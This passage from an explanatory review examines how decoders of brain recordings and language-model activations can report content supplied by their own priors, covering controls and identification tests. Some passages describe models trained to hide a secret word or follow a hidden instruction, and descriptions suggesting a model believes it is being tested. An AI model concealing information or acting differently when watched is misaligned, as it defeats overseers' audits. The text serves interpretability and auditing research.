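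The published settings allowed little such variation. The code first ran 1,000 steps of ordinary optimisation, then 500 sampling steps with a step size of at most 0.00016. Between the start and end of sampling, the average pixel changed by 4.89 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 2%, which was hardly visible. Successive samples also remained strongly correlated, which suggests that the procedure explored very little of the posterior. Raising the step size didn't improve the images and often damaged their structure.

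Even a working sampler would have made little difference to the result as presented, because the method keeps only the last sample. Averaging many samples or showing several side by side would have made use of the posterior.

The critics then compared four versions of the method, with and without the sampling step and with and without CLIP features. No version was consistently best across several measures of similarity to the target. One measure came from another network in the CLIP family and should, if anything, have favoured the versions that used CLIP features, so using it doesn't explain why those versions weren't consistently better.

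This comparison is good evidence that the two advertised additions contributed little, but it doesn't show that the 2024 method as a whole is no better than iCNN. Koide-Majima and her co-authors also changed how they decoded features, which image generator they used and how they measured the mismatch between features. All four versions appear to have kept those changes, so any benefit from them would not show up in the comparison.

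### The original authors' position

Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima do not appear to have replied to the reanalysis. *FAQ (English)* is undated and doesn't mention the reanalysis, but it discusses some of the same issues. Their Japanese review article, *How Can We Reconstruct Mental Imagery from Brain Activities?*, appeared in 2024, before the reanalysis.

On the sampling step, they say that an experiment in the original paper quantitatively demonstrated the value of Bayesian estimation. The critics reply that this experiment removed the image generator and did not test the sampling step. If they are right, the experiment supports the use of a learned prior, which Shen and colleagues had already introduced.

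The team also defends its comparison with iCNN, which used code and decoded features released by Kamitani's laboratory. The critics find the 50.3% puzzling, since human raters had identified over 80% of iCNN's imagery reconstructions in Shen and colleagues' study. The choice of pictures may explain some of the difference, because the 2024 evaluation left out geometric shapes. The team says that iCNN could reconstruct imagined shapes but struggled with imagined animals and objects.

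The authors left out human raters because results depend on who does the rating. They had prepared a test with human raters, but the journal's five reviewers did not ask for it. Variation among raters is a problem, but researchers can reduce it by using many raters and can report how much remains. Using a computed measure doesn't avoid the problem either, as the drop from 75% to chance shows.

The critical papers come largely from one group. Kamitani is an author of *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, the reanalysis, *Phantom Evidence*, the mathematical study of output dimension collapse and the review *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation*. He also co-developed iCNN, the baseline that performs well in several of these comparisons. Kamitani and Shirakawa note that they co-wrote the reanalysis and that it is a preprint under review. The two sides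 overlap, since Kei Majima co-wrote both the criticised 2024 study and *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*.

This matters most for claims that depend on judgement, such as how poor the unpublished reconstructions look. Anyone can check the identification formula on paper, and other researchers can run the code for the sampling step. The hold-out experiments by Kim and colleagues independently support the wider claim that category knowledge explains much of the success on NSD.

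### Designing an informative identification test

An identification test is informative only if a decoder with only a prior, or only a category, would usually fail it. The table gives the probability that each kind of decoder passes a single trial of each of four tests, on a set with 40 equally common categories. The values for realism and for the genuine decoder are assumptions, partly taken from Kamitani and Shirakawa's illustration, and the rest follow from the set-up.

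| Test | Decoder that recovers nothing | Decoder that recovers only the category | Decoder that recovers the individual picture | Likelihood ratio against "nothing" | Likelihood ratio against "only the category" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks realistic | 90% | 90% | 95% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Beats one random distractor | 50% | 98.75% | 100% | 2 | 1.01 |
| Picked out of 100, with random distractors | 1% | 37% | 90% | 90 | 2.4 |
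| Picked out of 100, all from the target's category | 1% | 1% | 50% | 50 | 50 |

Among 99 random distractors (wrong candidates), usually only two or three share the target's category, so a decoder that recovers only the category can pick at random from the few pictures in that category and be right 37% of the time. The ratio of 90 in Kamitani and Shirakawa's example applies only when the comparison is with a decoder that has recovered nothing. Their strict definition of T excludes recovering only the category, so the relevant ratio could be as low as 2.4.

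Drawing all the distractors from the target's category removes this advantage. The genuine decoder also does worse because the candidates are harder to tell apart, and its assumed success rate in the table is only 50%. This test still provides far more evidence about the individual picture than the test with random distractors.

NSD's test set has too few pictures for this, with about 25 per cluster on average and only 14 of zebras. But only the target needs a brain recording, so researchers could take 99 more zebra pictures from the rest of MS-COCO as distractors. They should prefer photographs that the decoder's translator never trained on. A ridge translator builds its predictions from training features, so the predictions may lie closer to training photographs than to a new target. This may have contributed to CLIP's near-zero score in the 8,860-way test, where all the distractors were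 training photographs.

Pictures within a category can still differ in simple ways. If the target shows a zebra at dusk and the distractors all show zebras in bright sun, a decoder can succeed by recovering only overall brightness. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend controlling such cues. Matching the distractors to the target in brightness and colour would show whether the output reflects anything else about the zebra.

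The similarity measure should not use the features that guided the image. This rules out CLIP for Brain-Diffuser and VGG19 for iCNN. A different network may not be independent either if it was trained on the same data or for the same purpose. Human raters avoid this problem, but asking them to choose between the target and one random distractor would have the same weakness as pairwise identification. Kneeland and colleagues reduced this weakness by comparing only targets of the same type.

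A test can also be too hard. A decoder that recovered a zebra's pose but not its markings might fail to pick it out of 100 zebras, and a score near zero would not show that it had recovered the pose. Researchers can repeat the test with increasingly similar distractors and report the level of similarity at which performance falls to chance. A decoder that failed only with the most similar distractors would have recovered a good deal. Kamitani and Shirakawa similarly advise against reducing performance to a single number, partly because researchers tend to optimise whatever number the field rewards. They prefer several tests that a decoder can fail separately, with the criteria fixed before anyone sees the outputs.

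Researchers should measure the chance level rather than assume it. With 100 candidates, guessing should succeed 1% of the time, but some pictures may be matched more often than others because they resemble the generator's typical output. If the full procedure picks the target 5% of the time when run on null signals, a 90% success rate gives a likelihood ratio of 18 instead of 90.

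## When decoders of artificial neural networks report absent content

Noise and a shortage of data cause much of the prior dominance in brain decoding, but both are much smaller problems in artificial networks. Their activations come without scanner noise, and decoders can learn from far more pairs than a scanner could supply. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained a decoder on 8.8 million passages of text, about a thousand times the number of photographs that Brain-Diffuser learned from. Researchers can also change any activation while the network runs.

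The decoder still has a prior. If the network has discarded a feature, even an exact recording of the activations holds no information about it, and a decoder that must report the feature anyway can only report what its prior makes likely. The same happens if the activations contain the feature in a form that the decoder hasn't learned to decode.

The failure can also be harder to notice than in brain decoding. Activations often preserve nearly all of the input, so a decoder can recover the input and fill in the rest from general knowledge. The language model that describes the activations is also often a copy of the network under study, so it has learned the same facts and its guesses will usually match what the network would have answered. An image generator used in brain decoding has no comparable overlap with the volunteer's memories.

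### Encoded, used or guessed

Suppose a language model reads "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and a decoder of its activations reports that the speaker is from Pakistan. The activations may encode the country, in which case they would differ if the model had learned that he is from France. The model may also use this information, in which case changing the encoded country would change what the model writes next. Or the decoder may have recovered only the name and guessed the country.

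A fact that is easy to guess may also be in the activations, but a decoder's reporting it is poor evidence that it is there. Li and colleagues call information privileged if researchers can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not from outside, for instance by prompting the model. Researchers who have the activations normally have the input as well, so they learn little from a decoder that only recovers the input.

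Researchers have to intervene on a network to show that it uses some information. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature associated with Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A decoded description can't by itself show that a network uses the information described, because the network may retain information that never affects its output.

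### Images generated from a network's representation

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, used a diffusion model to find out what image networks retain about a photograph. They trained it, without captions or labels, to generate images from the 2,048 numbers that the network ResNet-50 computes for each picture. These numbers serve directly as the latent features, so the method needs no separate model to translate activations into them.

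They generated several images from the same 2,048-number representation of a single photograph, each time with different starting noise. They treated whatever the images had in common as encoded in the representation, and whatever varied greatly as missing from it.

They applied this mainly to self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled photographs. Such a network is trained to represent altered copies of a picture, such as recoloured or cropped ones, similarly, so many researchers believed that its representations do not reflect these alterations. The network has a main part, the backbone, and a small projector on top that researchers usually discard after training. Images generated from the backbone's representation hardly varied and kept even an animal's pose and size, while those from the projector's representation varied much more.

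When Bordes and colleagues then changed the photograph's scale, removed its colour or shifted its background palette, the images generated from the backbone's representation changed accordingly. The generated images did not reflect vertical shifts of the photograph. So the backbone retains a good deal of information that its training was supposed to remove, and most of the invariance seems to arise in the projector.

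### Why constant details are not proof

A detail can appear in every sample simply because the prior favours it. If a representation records only that a photograph shows a dog, and 90% of the dogs in the generator's training set are on grass, seven samples will all show grass about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Thirty samples will all show it about 4% of the time, but if 99% of the training dogs are on grass, that figure rises to 74%.

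Altering the photograph is a better test. If the dog is shown on sand instead and the samples change to show sand, the representation must carry information about the ground. The images that tracked changes in scale and colour are therefore stronger evidence than the similarity of repeated samples.

A generator may ignore information that the representation contains, so variation in its outputs does not prove absence either. Bordes and colleagues tested a generator trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs with segmentation masks, which are flat coloured maps that mark the road, cars and buildings in a street scene. It reconstructed the masks poorly. The researchers then trained a new generator on masks, keeping the same self-supervised network, which had also learned only from ImageNet. The new generator's outputs almost matched the originals, so the representation had contained much of the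 missing information.

Some of that improvement may come from the new generator's prior, since masks of street scenes share a typical layout. An identification test among similar masks would show how much of each mask comes from the representation. Still, the experiment shows that a failure on unfamiliar pictures can come entirely from the decoder, even when the recording has no noise.

As a further check, Bordes and colleagues fed the generated images back into the network and compared each image's representation with those of 50,000 photographs, including the one that had supplied the original representation. For two of the self-supervised networks, the original photograph had an average rank of 1.00, so it was almost always the closest. For a network trained with labels, the average rank was 5.65.

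This check confirms that the generator's output is consistent with the representation, but it is weakest at catching invented details that the representation doesn't specify. If a network ignores backgrounds, for example, an invented background won't change the representation, and the image will pass.

In the most persuasive example, the decoder's output contradicts the photograph. Bordes and colleagues made small changes to a picture of a dog to cause errors in a network trained with labels. The picture still showed a dog, but images generated from the network's representation showed a lion. Someone guessing from the photograph would have said "dog", so the lion must come from the network's representation. Images generated from the self-supervised networks' representations still showed dogs.

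### Asking a language model about another's activations

For text, the decoder can be a language model that takes activations as input and writes a description or answers a question. We call this model the describer and the model that produced the activations the target. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at each layer.

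Li and colleagues tested two describers. Patchscopes, which needs no training, copies the activations for one token of the target's input into a second model as that model reads a prompt such as "The country of origin for x". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) uses the activations for all the tokens and requires first training the describer on questions and answers about activations.

In both cases, the describer was usually a copy of the target, either Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-8B. The test covered six kinds of fact that earlier researchers had used to evaluate describers. For example, the target read a passage that mentioned a country, and the describer had to name that country's currency. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

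As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the original passage and the question, without any activations. They also trained a separate model to recover the passage from the target's activations, then had the ordinary copy answer from the recovered text. The table gives average accuracy over the six kinds of fact.

| Source of the answer | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
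| Patchscopes, one token's activations | 38% | 27% |
| LIT, all tokens' activations | 64% | 61% |
| Original text, no activations | 64% | 68% |
| Text recovered from all tokens' activations | 64% | 68% |

The baseline does at least as well as both describers, so a good score on this test doesn't require access to the target. The target and the describer had learned the same facts, and either could have supplied the answer, so the comparison doesn't prove that LIT failed to read the target's knowledge.

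The recovered text shows that a model describing the activations would need to read little of the network's own processing. From the activations of all the tokens, the decoder recovered the text nearly word for word, with a BLEU score above 95 out of 100. From a single token's activations, the score was at most about 13, and the errors resembled those in brain decoding. For example, a passage about "moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back as one about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. The activations preserved the year and the kind of event, but the decoder supplied a different stadium.

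### Facts that contradict the describer's knowledge

Li and colleagues then tested the describer on facts that only the target had been trained on. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They generated 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person and trained the target on these texts. In the test, the target's input was only "My name is" followed by a name, and the describer had to report one of that person's attributes.

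In the original version, the attributes fit the names. For example, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, so he might come from France and like skiing. The table shows LIT's accuracy with Llama.

| | Target taught typical facts, typical answer counted as right | Target taught shuffled facts, taught answer counted as right | Target taught shuffled facts, typical answer counted as right |
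|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 94% |
| Food | 19% | 3% | 17% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Music | 33% | 6% | 49% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 36% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 42% |

LIT evidently recovered the person's name from the activations and guessed the country from it. When the target had learned typical facts, LIT got the country right twice as often as a baseline that received only the name, which was right 36% of the time. But when the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, LIT still tended to answer Pakistan. When the target had learned atypical facts like this, LIT's answers matched the typical country 94% of the time, even more often than when it had learned the typical facts. Part of LIT's lead over the baseline may come from the scoring, because the baseline's replies were often too wordy to reach the answer within 20 tokens.

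Patchscopes did better on two of the shuffled attributes, with 24% for sports and 27% for board games. But it produces one answer for each of the describer's 32 layers, and the scoring accepts a correct word in any of them. This raises the same problem as choosing the best of five images, on a larger scale. If each answer had a 1% chance of being right, at least one of 32 independent answers would be right 28% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore asked a model the same questions 32 times without any activations. It reached 19% on both attributes, so most of the apparent success needed no information from the target.

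The question can also influence the answer. In one example, the target had read about a New Zealand coin, and the question stated that the currency must be the shekel. LIT replied that the currency was "indeed the Shekel". Even harmless changes in wording sometimes lowered the scores substantially.

### When the describer returns nothing correct

A third version of the test used invented names and attributes, such as a sport called Zephyrball. Both describers scored 0% on every attribute, but the target recalled 50% to 92% of the facts, depending on the attribute, when Li and colleagues questioned it directly. The facts were therefore in the target's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

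But a fact stored in the weights doesn't necessarily appear in the activations for every prompt. The target might retrieve a favourite sport only when the text mentions sport, and "My name is" followed by a name doesn't mention it. If so, the sport was never in the activations, and a score of 0% doesn't show that the describer misread them.

To check, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the attributes from the activations. They used 200 invented people and ten possible values for each attribute. The probe was right 18% to 38% of the time on people left out of its training, while guessing would be right 10% of the time if the values are equally common. This suggests that the activations contained some of the information, though possibly not much.

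When the describer was also taught about the invented world, LIT averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35% on people the describer had not seen, compared with 25% for the probe. But they scored 27% and 37% when only the describer had learned about the invented world, where a faithful describer should have scored zero. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because in the second test the describer had learned about the people concerned. A describer that has learned the possible answers can often guess one of them, whatever the target has learned.

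The shuffled test is the best evidence of prior dominance here, because the describer confidently returned answers that the target had been trained to contradict. The zero scores show that these describers fail to report unfamiliar facts, but not whether the facts were available to report. The results also cover only models of about eight billion parameters, and Li and colleagues say larger ones might behave differently.

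### Activation oracles

A later study offers the strongest evidence that a describer can report facts absent from the input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on about a million examples. Some asked about a model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the activations. The researchers place activations into the describer's prompt at marked positions, using

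h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the target's activation and h is the describer's own activation at that position. The rescaling gives every input the same strength, so the method works with activations from many sources. It also means that a vector containing almost nothing arrives at full strength, and its small size can't warn the describer that there is little to report.

The targets included 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The describer had not been trained on these models' activations, and the word didn't appear in the text the models read. The describer named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on a model's internals. In another test, a model followed a hidden instruction, and the describer identified it in 59% of cases, compared with 52%.

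General knowledge can't easily explain these results, because nothing in the input points to a particular secret. But the information may not be privileged in Li and colleagues' sense. Researchers could also extract secrets by prompting the models to complete a phrase such as "The secret is", and the describer matched or beat the best such method on only two of three tasks.

Karvonen and colleagues also built a version of the shuffled test, with 100 invented people. Accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained describer to about 14% for the trained ones on three open models, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five people, so guessing among the values would be right about 3–5% of the time. The best possible score is unknown, because the targets correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people but were near chance on yes-or-no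 versions, which suggests that they had not learned the facts very robustly.

More varied training helped, as it did in Shirakawa and colleagues' simulations. On one model, adding the task of predicting nearby words improved most scores even when the total number of examples stayed at 400,000. A larger training set helped too.

These results make it unlikely that describers can only repeat their own knowledge, but they don't make any single answer reliable. The describer was wrong about the secret word 79% of the time, and Karvonen and colleagues say it often guesses because it was never trained to express uncertainty.

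The credibility of an answer depends on how often the describer gives it when it is false, which Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring. Suppose an auditor knows that the secret is one of 20 equally likely words, and the describer answers "tree". If it gives this answer for 21% of models whose secret is "tree" and 1% of the others, the answer has about a 53% chance of being right. If it gives this answer for 4% of the others, because "tree" is a common guess, the chance is only about 22%. Running the describer on models without any secret would help to estimate how often it answers "tree" when that is wrong.

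### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder can be trained without the correct answers that Karvonen and colleagues needed to train their describers. According to Šekrst and Geld, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one in 2026 from two modified copies of the target model. One copy describes an activation h in a few phrases, and the other turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

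The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over the test set. Always returning h̄ scores 0, and perfect recovery scores 1. For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8.

The zero point gives this score a built-in baseline that many image scores lack. But Šekrst and Geld argue that the score only tests whether a description identifies the activation. Suppose a network has just two activations, one for cats and one for dogs. If the describer always wrote "dog" for cats and "cat" for dogs, the second copy could learn this code and recover both activations perfectly, even though every description was false.

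Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made such codes less likely by first training the describer on summaries of the text that the target had processed, then penalising it for departing from that style. This keeps the descriptions readable but doesn't ensure that each detail is true. It also gives the describer a prior for what a plausible summary contains.

The researchers therefore drew their evidence from checks other than the reconstruction score. In one, the target model was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description at the line break mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", converted both descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the target's activations. The target then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another, descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user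 as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data with translated prompts but untranslated responses.

The faulty data is good evidence because the researchers could confirm it without the describer. The rhyme experiment shows that the edited description corresponds to a direction that affects the target's writing. The experiment is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because a push towards "mouse" might work even if the target had not yet planned on "rabbit". Applying the same push where the description mentions neither word would help show whether it works without such a plan.

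Šekrst and Geld raise a similar doubt about descriptions saying that a model believes it is being tested. Several manipulations moved this measure in the expected direction, but a model that only detected artificial wording in the prompt would have produced the same changes.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions make verifiably false claims about the input, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that more training made the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also led to more unsupported details, so a rising usefulness score can hide an increase in hallucination.

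Chen attributes part of the problem to rewarding a single best guess of the activation. Suppose an activation is one number. Under one description, it is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Under another, it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so the usual reward can't distinguish the descriptions. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description according to the whole range of activations that fit it. On three families of models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

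In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) test whether descriptions can help an auditor find hidden knowledge, recognise that a hint misled a model, or catch something the model silently made up. Scores on all the tests improved early in training, but some fell after long training. They also report fewer false claims and better scores after extending the method, for instance by using activations from several layers and positions.

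### Which controls carry over

| Control | What it tests | Where researchers have run it | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-only baseline | Whether the task needs activations at all | Li and colleagues, on common facts and invented people | Routine use with new describers |
| Facts that contradict the decoder's knowledge | Whether answers follow the target or the decoder | Li and colleagues; Karvonen and colleagues, on their own version | Larger targets, with prompts that make the target recall the fact |
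| Activations swapped between networks | Whether answers reflect the network as well as the input | Li and colleagues, in effect, with targets taught different facts | A set of inputs on which two models answer differently, as Li and colleagues propose |
| Activations from an untrained network | Whether a detail depends on what the network learned | Bordes and colleagues, for images | The same test for text describers |
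| Edits to one feature | Whether one part of the output changes, and only that part | Bordes and colleagues, for images; Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, through edited descriptions | One test that measures the decoder's other answers and the network's behaviour |

Swapping signals to test a decoder needs more care with artificial networks than with brains. The usual null-signal control gives the decoder a recording from another trial, and the equivalent here is to give it activations from another input. LIT would easily pass this test even though it was only guessing from the name, because its answer would change if it received the activations for a French name instead of a Pakistani one. Researchers need to keep the input the same and change the network.

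In Li and colleagues' results, averaged over the six attributes, LIT gave the typical answer 33% of the time when the target had learned the typical facts and 40% when it had learned shuffled ones. A describer that read the target's knowledge should have given the typical answer much more often in the first case. Karvonen and colleagues use a related method to find what additional training changed in a model. They run the original and retrained versions on the same text and give the describer only the difference between their activations, which removes much of what the two have in common, including information about the input.

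An untrained network has random weights but still passes on information about its input, so a detail that a decoder recovers equally well from trained and untrained networks is no evidence of anything the network learned. Bordes and colleagues compared images generated from trained and untrained versions of ResNet-50, using photographs of a dog and of the Earth. For text, Karvonen and colleagues' main comparison instead uses an untrained describer, which measures the benefit of training the describer but doesn't test the network being described. A describer for an untrained network would need to be trained on that network's activations, since otherwise it might fail only because they were unfamiliar.

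Bordes and colleagues also edited representations. In the representation of a photograph of a dog wearing clothes, they set to zero the numbers that were most often active for similar pictures. The generator then produced clothes without a dog. When they instead replaced those numbers with values from a photograph of another, unclothed dog, the generator produced the second dog wearing clothes. These examples suggest that different numbers represent the dog and the clothes. But the researchers edited many numbers at once, judged the results by eye, and did not test whether the network itself uses the two sets of numbers separately.

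In a fuller test, researchers would change one feature of the activations, ask the decoder about many features, and check that only the answer about that feature changes. They would then run the network from the edited activations to see whether its behaviour changes as the new answer implies. If only the answer changed, the decoder would have read something that the network doesn't use for that task. A change in behaviour with no change in the answer would mean that the decoder had failed to detect something the network does use, and that its prior may have supplied the answer.
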